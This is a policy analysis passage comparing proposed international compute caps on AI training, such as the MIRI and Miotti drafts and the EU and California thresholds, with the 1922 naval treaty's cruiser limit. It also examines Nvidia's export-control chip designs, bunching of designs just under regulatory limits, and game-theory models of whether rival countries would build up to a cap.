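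Both versions of the bill are in committee. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what AI legislation would follow. Any bill would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has issued an executive order ruling out mandatory licences for new models. The bill also calls for international agreements against superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, but by itself it would not stop developers in other countries.

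### What Washington and Beijing agreed in November

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would take the dialogue forward there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four aims for the dialogue, none of which is a limit on AI: preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and setting up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

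Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the two governments left this out of their written statements. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that they have not explained how it would work or be monitored. Even if both sides keep to it, the agreement restricts how armed forces use AI and does not limit how powerful the AI may be.

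Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, a limit that one side imposes on the other. At the start of December 2026, no governments had agreed on a binding cap on AI computing or capability.

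### The MIRI draft of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It was written by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at every mental task. The proposed treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, possibly for decades.

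A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the treaty. The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the team estimates that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The Washington conference had an easier task because its five signatories already owned nearly all the world's modern warships.

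The draft sets limits on training a model and lower ones on post-training, the further training that refines a model's skills and behaviour. It also bans keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 such chips would need 730 days to reach the highest limit. The table scales that figure down for the other two limits.

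| Limit in the draft | FLOP | What happens above it | Time for 16 H100 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | The developer needs approval in advance, and inspectors monitor the run | About 7 days |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | Post-training is banned | 73 days |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Training is banned | 730 days |

A group with 16 chips could therefore cross the lowest limit in a week. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters that small, but thinks they might notice one that ran for two years. Higher limits would have been easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips are much harder to hide than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

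MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP mainly because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It therefore set the cap well below the computing used to train the most powerful models of 2025, although it does not think those models were dangerous in the way it worries about. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, though neither was the strongest model of its time. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

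The second reason is that training methods would improve before an agreement came into force. MIRI cites research that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, and it expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. By then, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP did when MIRI was writing. At that rate, a legal model could equal DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months.

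The case for a low cap is weaker if the danger is far off, and no measurement yet settles how close it is. A cap at a million dollars' worth of training would give up much of what larger models could do for medicine, science or business. MIRI accepts that too low a cap would waste much value. It would allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and let negotiators change the numbers.

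The Washington delegates set their limit near the top of what any navy was considering for a cruiser, while MIRI's draft would set one below models that several companies have already built. The draft would let people keep using those models, and post-train them within a limit of 10^23 FLOP, much as Britain kept the battlecruiser *Hood*. The countries with the strongest models would keep some of their lead, at least at first, although Scher and colleagues expect the United States to give up its lead eventually.

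Like the cruiser limit, the cap applies to each model and does not limit how many a country may train. But the draft gives supervisors more control over numbers than the 1922 treaty did. A developer would need approval for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and the coalition would track all advanced chips and inspect the buildings that house them. The naval powers never had the right to inspect each other's ships.

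### Miotti's draft and limits at the human level

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed banning systems above 10^24 FLOP, two years before MIRI used the same figure. The treaty would have required developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP to meet safety rules such as outside audits and protection against theft.

That draft was stricter than MIRI's on existing models. It would have banned possessing or using any system above the cap, as well as training new ones, so companies would have had to withdraw models already on sale. The signatories would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expected them to lower as training methods improved. A new international agency could have lifted the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

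Miotti also included a capability cap, a ban on AI that reaches human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks. A system below 10^24 FLOP would still be illegal under the draft if it were that capable. The draft includes no test for deciding whether a system has reached that level.

Miotti was then at Conjecture, a London AI company whose founders had proposed a different way of keeping AI near the human level, which they called cognitive emulation. Developers would build systems that reason in steps a person can follow, with roughly human strengths and limits, so that users would know what the systems could and could not do. This is a plan for designing AI rather than a rule a government could enforce, and it depends on finding a technical way to make AI reasoning understandable to people. A treaty could require such designs only if inspectors could tell a system that reasons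 like a person from one that only appears to.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has argued that people should not build general AI that surpasses them. His 2023 essay *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* proposed hard limits on the computing used both to train and to run models, checked by security features in the chips. He wants to keep the capabilities of AI systems below a human standard, but the legal limit would be on the number of computing operations.

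The table sets out the main texts. The two drafts and the superintelligence bill would each cap compute, but none would limit the number of models below that cap.

| Text | Status | Limit on training | Lower threshold for duties | Separate limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | None | 10^25 | None of this kind |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | 10^25, during the pause | None during the pause | Ban on superintelligence |
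| Miotti's draft | Proposal, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | Ban on human-level AI |
| MIRI's draft | Proposal, 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | None in numbers, but a ban on research towards superintelligence |

### Why drafters count operations

MIRI would rather limit abilities directly, but a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, and by then it might be too late to contain a dangerous one.

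When the training method and data quality are fixed, a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more FLOP. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and companies use them to forecast the results of large training runs from small experiments. But the error doesn't translate directly into abilities such as writing a computer virus or doing research, so the link has to be estimated from tests that may not reflect real work. Methods and data are also improving quickly, so they don't stay fixed as the scaling laws assume. MIRI concludes that scaling laws can't be used to determine how many FLOP would be dangerous.

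A developer can count FLOP more reliably than cruiser designers could forecast a ship's weight, where they could miss by hundreds of tons. It can estimate the total before a training run begins, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips. The developer can also watch the count during the run and stop at the limit, so it is much less likely to exceed the limit by accident or leave part of its allowance unused. FLOP rise with the cost of training and, roughly, with the resulting model's ability.

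In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks governments may eventually be able to limit specific AI capabilities, such as self-replication without help, cyberattacks of a certain level or doing a large share of today's mental work. These limits would not need loosening as methods improved, because they would apply to the danger itself. But nobody has yet defined such capabilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around, and governments might disagree about which ones are valuable enough to allow. For now Finke prefers a compute cap, because other governments could verify it.

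### What FLOP and standard displacement leave out

Standard displacement left out a ship's fuel. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing a model uses when it runs. A model that spends longer working through a hard problem often does better on it, and the owner of a finished model can run many copies at once. A cap on training counts none of this. Aguirre's limits on running models would cover some of it, and MIRI's proposal would do so only indirectly, by monitoring chips. MIRI admits that researchers understand the effects of post-training and of computing at run time less well than those of initial training.

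Drafters would also have to agree on which operations count. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but many developers now train partly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory and run much faster on modern chips. Read literally, the definition would exclude much of that training. The House bill counts "integer or floating-point operations", which is broader, but it would count an 8-bit operation the same as a more precise 32-bit one. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has such ambiguities.

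Standard displacement was also easier to check afterward than FLOP. It described the finished ship, so a dockyard could discover years later that a cruiser was too heavy, as the one at Gibraltar reportedly did with *Gorizia*. A finished AI model is a file of numbers that shows how large the model is, but not how many operations went into training it. An inspector who arrived after training would have to rely on records of the chips or electricity used. MIRI therefore wants to monitor chips continuously and would at first keep inspectors on site.

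Neither measure captures quality. Later treaty cruisers had better protection than the first ones under the same limit, and AI training methods improve much faster than ship design did. Better weight estimates gave American cruiser designers about another 9 per cent of the limit to use, a gain they could make only once. At the rate MIRI cites, better training methods each year triple what a given number of FLOP can achieve.

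MIRI's draft would also ban research on better training methods if it led towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check that monitored runs used only methods from before the agreement. MIRI says this involves two gambles. One is that 10^24 FLOP with those methods cannot produce superintelligence. The other is that even secret research could not reduce the compute needed to 10^22 FLOP, below which runs would not be monitored. The research ban is probably harder to enforce than the cap, because a new method can start as an idea, without the building full of chips that a large training run needs.

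### Finke's paper and the treaty's exit clause

Finke expects that if governments adopted only the compute cap, AI would keep improving even if the cap were below what developers commonly use, because data and methods would get better. If methods kept improving threefold each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after five years would achieve as much as one of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The real gain would probably be smaller, since researchers rely partly on large runs to learn which methods work.

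Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that with a fixed date, developers who expect the limit to lapse can prepare for its end. Japan did this with the ships it timed for completion in 1937.

He would also let a country withdraw on four months' notice if, for example, a state outside the agreement was about to catch up. He chose four months because the quickest large AI data centre took that long to build. The naval powers had to give two years' notice, but a cruiser took about three years to build.

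Finke would leave the right to withdraw out of an AI treaty if no outside state could catch up, partly because of what he calls the "relative success" of the Washington treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent, since any one of the five powers could end it for everybody without giving a reason, as Japan did. Finke describes this clause, but he places Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, when Japan actually gave it in December 1934, less than 13 years after the signing. This matters for his argument because a treaty that held for 24 years would be much better evidence that countries keep to limits they can't easily leave.

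He adds that several parties had broken the treaty by then, fully or in spirit, but doesn't say how. He also doesn't mention cruisers, although the cruiser limit is the part of the treaty most like the compute cap he assumes.

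## How chip makers and AI developers act near numerical limits

No government has capped the computing used to train AI, so there are no examples of rival developers working just under a cap. Two existing kinds of rule offer the closest comparison. Since 2022 the United States has limited the performance of the AI chips that companies may sell to China without a licence, and chip makers have designed products to meet those limits. The European Union and California attach duties to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, which gives developers a reason to stay below that number, though a weaker one than a cap would.

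### The 2022 limits and Nvidia's first chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, set the first limits on 7 October 2022. It said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that it wanted to keep China from using advanced chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. A company needed a licence to sell China a chip that reached both of two limits, and the Bureau expected to refuse most applications.

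The first limit was a performance score of 4,800. The Bureau calculated the score by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A chip that did 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scored 4,800. The second limit was 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, made two chips that reached both limits, the A100 and the H100. The rule covered only chips that reached both, so Nvidia needed to bring only one measure below its limit. It slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the arithmetic speed the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the designs were legal and that Nvidia built them around the link limit.

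The table gives approximate figures for the fastest version of each chip. The H20 came later, after the rules had changed.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H800, for China | 15,800 | 400 | 3.4 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

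The H800 scored more than three times the performance limit. Nvidia kept link speeds a third below what the rule allowed, so these chips were not built right up to that limit the way the treaty cruisers were.

Link speed matters because developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which spend more time waiting for each other's partial results when the links are slower. Chinese developers made up for some of this with better software. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips. The company reported that it trained its V3 model, on which it later built R1, with 2,048 H800s in about two months, not counting earlier experiments. The result fits what American officials had concluded by 2023, that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.

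### The H20 and the limits of 2023

That phrase comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the limits that October. The Bureau dropped the link limit and judged chips by their computing performance. It also added a measure of density, the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, because it feared that Chinese companies would buy many smaller chips and combine them. The new rules for selling data-centre chips to China were as follows.

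| Performance score | Score per square millimetre | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the Bureau and wait 25 days |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the Bureau and wait 25 days |

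The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 on a chip of about 814 square millimetres, or 2.9 per square millimetre. That was 1.3 per cent below the score of 2,400 that would have put it in the third row. The Bureau exempted chips not meant for data centres if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip scored above that, so it made a slightly slower version for China that scored about 4,700.

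The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the rules did not limit link speed or memory speed, so Nvidia kept the H100's links and gave the H20 faster memory. When a finished model generates an answer, much of the time goes to fetching stored numbers from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 was therefore good for running large models despite its low score, though it was poor for training them.

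Reuters reported in February 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had increased their orders for Nvidia's H20 chip after DeepSeek's models became popular. In April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speed, to China. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. The US government let sales resume that summer, but by then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

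Under the cruiser treaties, navies put their effort into whatever the rules did not limit, and Nvidia did the same twice in about a year. It first complied by slowing the links between its chips while keeping their arithmetic performance. Once the rule limited arithmetic, it kept memory and links. Each time, American officials extended the rule to cover what Nvidia had kept.

### Limits drawn around existing chips

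The limits of January 2026 appear to have been set to fit existing chips. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that companies could sell China Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

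Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a technology supplier's blog, gives the MI325X a performance score of 20,800, within 1 per cent of the limit, and the H200 a score of 15,832. AMD was selling the MI325X long before the Bureau wrote the limit. The Bureau names both chips as examples, so it almost certainly chose numbers that would let them through. The British explained the cruiser limit similarly, as a ceiling just above the largest modern cruiser afloat. A product just below a limit is therefore weak evidence that the limit shaped it, unless the designer knew the limit beforehand.

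The new rule also made it hard to design another chip like the H20 to fit the limits, because it covered only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published it. Exporters had to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The naval powers, by contrast, weighed their own cruisers and accepted each other's figures.

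The Bureau also capped total shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers. The earlier rules had limited each chip's specifications but not the number of permitted chips, just as the 1922 treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers.

### Sellers and treaty rivals

A chip maker selling under one government's export rule is in a different position from a navy bound by a treaty. Nvidia already had faster chips and cut them down to what the law allowed. It would have sold the H100 to Chinese companies if it could. The export cases include no company that made a modest chip more powerful because the limit permitted it, whereas the treaty limit led France to move from 7,250-ton cruisers to 10,000-ton ones.

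The motives also differ. France and Japan had to consider what would happen if their cruisers met stronger ones, while Nvidia had to consider customers who would pay more for a faster chip or buy from someone else. Commercial competition can push a seller to a limit quite effectively, but a company that falls short faces lost sales rather than possible defeat in war.

China had also not agreed to the limits. Its companies were free to design their own chips, and the Bureau cited reports that some were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. A treaty would bind the buyers' government too, but it would be slower to change. A year after issuing its limits, the Bureau rewrote them without asking anyone abroad, whereas Britain sought a lower cruiser limit at Geneva in 1927 and did not get one until 1936.

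### How economists measure bunching

To tell whether a limit attracts designs, a researcher must estimate what people would have built without it. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee did this for Japanese cars in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018). Japan's fuel-economy target for each new car fell in steps as the car's weight rose. Under the targets for 2010, a petrol car of 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometres on a litre, while one of 1,266 kilograms needed only 13. A manufacturer could therefore get a much easier target by adding a few kilograms to a car just under a step.

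Ito and Sallee counted the cars on sale at each weight between 2001 and 2013. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the weights closest to each step in the targets, and treated it as the pattern that would have existed without steps. They counted the cars above the curve at each step as bunching, and found large spikes exactly where the targets dropped.

When the government revised the standards and moved the steps, the spikes moved to the new weights. This suggests that the standards caused the spikes, rather than engineers' or marketing departments' preferences for particular weights. Ito and Sallee estimated that manufacturers made about a tenth of Japan's cars heavier in response to the policy, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so part of the response worked against the purpose of the rule.

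These cars resemble the cruisers more than Nvidia's chips do, because their makers added weight to reach a line the cars would otherwise have stayed below. But a carmaker gained an easier target by reaching the weight, while a navy gained nothing from the treaty for reaching 10,000 tons and wanted the larger ship for its own sake. Ito and Sallee also had thousands of cars to count, compared with 59 cruisers in 19 classes, and a change in the rules during the period they studied.

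### AI models near 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The same method would work for AI models if enough of them were close to a threshold. The best public source is a database of notable models from the research organisation Epoch AI, which includes estimates of the compute used to train each one. Kumar and Manning used it in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) to forecast how many models would exceed the legal thresholds. They did not examine whether models cluster just below the thresholds, which remains an open question.

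The forecast is fitted to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. It first projects the total compute that companies will use for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. It then assigns part of that compute to training and divides this part among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in earlier years.

| Models above | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 | 45 (32 to 64) | 165 (103 to 306) |
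| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3 to 11) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The figures are median forecasts, with 90 per cent ranges for the later years. For 2024, Epoch AI's data showed 24 models above 10^25, almost the same as the forecast. This match is weaker evidence of the forecast's accuracy than it seems, because Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model from the data.

The forecast could serve as the equivalent of Ito and Sallee's smooth curve. All of the fitted data predate August 2025, when the EU's duties began to apply, so the forecast describes roughly what developers would do if they ignored the threshold. Later counts that showed fewer models than forecast just above 10^25 and more just below would be evidence of bunching. A shortage above the threshold would not be enough on its own, because spending on compute could have grown more slowly. Kumar and Manning also point out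 that the rules might make companies less willing to release models above a threshold, and a company could train such a model and not sell it in Europe.

There have been too few models to test whether developers aim just below a threshold. By 2023 the database held 15 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and four above 10^25. If those 15 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, fewer than one would be expected within 10 per cent of 10^25. Two or three there would be more than expected, but chance could easily produce them.

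The measurements are also rough. Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from what they do disclose. With estimates that could be wrong by half, outside researchers generally cannot tell a model that stopped at 0.95 × 10^25 from one that went on to 1.2 × 10^25, though a regulator with the developers' own records could.

Leading AI companies did not stop at 10^25 when the EU settled on that figure in December 2023. The number of models above it rose from 4 at the end of that year to 24 a year later, and to about 30 by April 2025. The rule did not yet impose any obligations on those developers, so the increase doesn't show how they would respond once it did.

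The higher threshold has had even less time to work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, when hardly any models had reached that level. A second federal rule with the same threshold would have controlled exports of such models and the most advanced chips. The Bureau scrapped it in May 2025, 48 hours before it was due to take effect, according to Kharon, a sanctions and trade research company. California began applying safety duties at 10^26 FLOP in January 2026.

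### Why duties should attract less bunching than a ban

A developer that wants to train above a threshold will compare what it would lose by stopping there with the consequences of going further. Under a reporting rule, it would have to meet the rule's duties. Under a ban, it would face legal penalties and lose the model, and a company that intends to obey the law would not exceed the threshold.

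A simple calculation shows how far apart the two are. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds the same amount to a model's value, while training cost rises in proportion to compute, at MIRI's rough rate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. If a developer's most profitable training run is *r* times a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, stopping at the threshold reduces its profit by $10 million × (*r* ln *r* − *r* + 1). Suppose also that the duties that apply above the threshold cost $1 million, an illustrative figure.

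| Run the developer would prefer | Loss from stopping at 10^25 | With $1 million of duties | With a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | $0.2 million | Stops at the line | Stops at the line |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | $1.1 million | Goes ahead | Stops at the line |
| 2 × 10^25 | $3.9 million | Goes ahead | Stops at the line |
| 10 × 10^25 | $140 million | Goes ahead | Stops at the line |

Under these assumptions, the duties would hold back only developers whose ideal training run was above the threshold but less than 1.5 times its size. A developer gives up little profit by stopping at the threshold if its ideal run is only slightly larger, but the loss grows quickly as the ideal run gets larger. A ban would hold back every developer who wanted to exceed the threshold, so far more models would end up just below it.

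Growth in training compute makes a fixed reporting threshold even weaker. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the compute used for the leading models has been growing four to five times a year. At that rate, a company that trimmed a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to stay under the threshold one year would want 5 or 6 × 10^25 the next, and by the reasoning in the table would then accept the duties.

In this calculation, neither rule changes the plans of a developer that prefers a run below 10^25. A small developer has no reason to scale up to that line, because the calculation assumes each company considers only its own costs and sales and has no rival to match.

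### Criticism of compute thresholds

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models, expects developers to game compute thresholds. It argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) that a threshold gives companies a reason to put effort into staying below the number instead of reducing risks. It also thinks the rules will miss dangerous models, because smaller models increasingly match larger ones. It cites, for example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) that outperformed Falcon, which has 180 billion.

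The comparison is between models released at different times, so it shows how quickly training methods improved. It is weaker evidence that a developer could do without compute at any one moment and still keep up with its competitors. Cohere also complained that few existing models reached the thresholds, but this was already becoming out of date when it published the paper in July 2024. It had an interest in the question, since it might one day face the duties itself. Its prediction about gaming is nonetheless plausible, and the A800 is a fair example of a company meeting a numerical rule while keeping most of what the rule was meant to limit.

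Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, an AI developer subject to such rules, reach a milder conclusion in a joint article. They write that when the EU drafted its threshold, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute went into the first stage of training, where models learn to predict text, and more compute reliably meant a better model. Developers now get large gains from later stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 48 per cent of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A successor scored 77 per cent after further training in reasoning and with more time to work on each question. They estimate that this further training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used in the first stage, and add that some uses of compute that improve a model fall outside the official count.

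The authors still think compute thresholds are useful as a first filter, because compute is easy to check and roughly comparable across companies. They would add tests of what models can do, and perhaps regulate companies or particular uses of AI instead of individual models.

If this account is right, a developer that can improve a model without adding much to the count loses less by stopping at a threshold. More developers would then find it worthwhile to stay below a threshold that triggered only duties, and more models might gather below it in future than the simpler calculation above would imply.

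Cohere recommends thresholds that move with the state of the art, based on scores in regularly updated tests. Kumar and Manning examined a version based on compute. A regulator could apply duties to any model within a factor of ten of the largest one trained so far, and update that figure every few months. On their forecast, this would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold of 10^25 would keep rising. Developers would also have no permanent number to design towards. A moving threshold works only for duties, because a ban that rose with the largest model would not stop anyone from training a larger one.

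## Whether rivals would build up to an AI cap

The worry that rivals would treat an AI cap as navies treated 10,000 tons can be put as premises and a conclusion:

1. The cap is higher than what some rivals have built.
2. A system at the cap beats one below it.
3. Each rival may have as many systems at the cap as it likes and use them as it likes.
4. The rivals below the cap can afford to reach it.
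5. Therefore they build up to it, and some build systems that they would otherwise have done without.

All of this was roughly true of the five navies in the 1920s.

### Two rivals under one cap

Suppose countries A and B agree on a cap when both have models well below it. Each can keep its current model or spend 3 units to build one at the cap, where a unit is a fixed amount of whatever governments value. The new model is worth 1 unit at home, through better services and research. If one country's model is ahead, it gains 5 units and the other country loses 5.

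| | B stays below | B builds to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A stays below | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B +3 |
| A builds to the cap | A +3, B −5 | A −2, B −2 |

Whatever B does, A is 3 units better off building. B faces the same choice, so both build, and each ends up 2 units worse off than if neither had. The numbers are invented, but the rule is general. A rival gains by building when the value of the lead it wins or cancels, plus the model's value at home, exceeds the cost of building. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

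| Change | B's gain from building | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 | Both build |
| Both countries already have models at the cap | No larger model is legal | Nobody moves up |
| The better model gives a lead worth only 1 | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | Neither builds |
| A limit on total computing means that a large run displaces other work worth 4 | 5 + 1 − 3 − 4 = −1 | Neither builds |
| Chips are scarce in B, so the run costs B 8 | 5 + 1 − 8 = −2 | Only A builds, and B loses 5 |
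| There is no cap, and A moves ahead again whenever B catches up | 0 + 1 − 3 = −2 | B does not try |

### How high the cap is, and who can reach it

Proposed caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, lists bans on training above 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The table also shows estimates of what a run of each size would require, scaled up from MIRI's figures of $1 million and 16 H100 chips running for 730 days for a 10^24 FLOP run.

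| Cap in FLOP | Proposed by | Cost of a run | H100 chips for a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | $1 million | 195 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10 million | 1,950 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre, and Miotti in a later plan than his 2023 draft | $1 billion | 195,000 |

It is hard to find an AI cap that many rivals are below and can also reach. Almost any government could afford a training run of 10^24 operations, but the leading developers are well past that level, so only weak rivals would have room to build up to it. A cap of 10^27 was above the largest known runs of 2025 and would have left everyone room to grow, but few could have afforded to reach it. The cruiser limit met both conditions, since a 10,000-ton ship cost about $10 million, which all five powers could afford.

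Chips may matter more than money. The Straits Times reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy with a licence, and that China was probably many years behind in making its own. He had reason to stress the success of his government's policy. If he was right, China could remain below a cap of 10^27 for years. This matches the case in the table where only A builds, and a country that expected to be B would have little reason to sign.

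A country that is behind can also learn from the leader, which makes catching up easier. Gan (2026) calls this diffusion in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of an agreement to pause AI. In his main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. Gan derives the 81 per cent from assumed lead and catch-up times rather than measuring it. But if diffusion is anywhere near that strong, much of the convergence on a cap would happen with little effort and without any decision to match a rival.

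### What a model at the cap is worth

Under a capability cap, a system at the limit is by definition more capable than one below it. This isn't always true under a compute cap, which limits an input to capability. At the rate of improvement that MIRI cites, a model trained with a third of the permitted compute, using methods a year newer, would match a model at the cap. The model trained with more compute is reliably better only if both developers have similar methods and data.

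Developers would therefore compete partly on methods and on whatever else the cap doesn't limit. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, predicted in 2023 that companies would use technicalities to get around a legal definition of "frontier" models, for example by using fewer parameters more efficiently. Developers could also let a finished model run longer on each problem.

The value of being ahead is harder to estimate than the size of the lead. Gan assumes that overtaking a rival is valuable even if the lead lasts only a few months, perhaps because a country could use it before the rival recovered. But when he simulates a follower that secretly overtakes a leader during a three-year pause, the leader restarts and still reaches the last stage first, at month 39.6. If only reaching the last stage first mattered, a short lead would be worth little. In the payoff example, whether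 anyone builds depends on whether a lead is worth 5 units or 1.

### Copies and running time

A navy that wanted another treaty cruiser had to pay for another ship, but an AI developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing and pays only for the chips that run the copies. One model trained at the cap could therefore serve a whole country, and rivals would compete by buying chips to run more copies.

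Countries would also have less reason to build up to a low cap because models are easy to copy. A country with no model above 10^24 FLOP could match its neighbours by downloading DeepSeek-R1, a publicly released model trained with about four times that much compute, instead of training its own. MIRI's draft would leave such models in use.

Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would restrict running AI models as well as training them. Miotti's plan would limit processing speed to 10^19 operations a second, equal to roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's would limit it to 10^20, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Such limits could close much of the gap left by a training cap, although an owner might be able to divide the work among separate systems that each stayed below the limit.

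### Whether the cap would draw anyone up

A cap leads a rival to build bigger systems only if the rival would otherwise have stopped below it. The leading developers have been scaling up their training runs quickly without a cap. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so Chinese developers are evidently trying to reach the frontier too. A cap could hold these companies back, but it is unlikely to make them build bigger systems than they already planned.

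The countries a cap might attract are those that have given up on catching the leader. Without a cap, a country that spends 3 units on catching up may find that the leader has moved on, leaving it with only the 1 unit of value at home. With a cap, the leader has to stop, and the same 3 units buy a model that no rival can lawfully outclass, at least in compute. France was in a similar position in 1922, when its rivals could no longer lawfully build a cruiser larger than 10,000 tons.

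This reasoning assumes that being slightly behind is as bad as being far behind. If a narrow gap does less harm than a wide one, the weaker country already has a reason to keep building without a cap, so a cap changes its plans less. I expect the effect to be small, and strongest for a cap near $10 million per training run, an amount a middling power could afford but has not yet needed to spend.

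### When rivals are meant to meet at the cap

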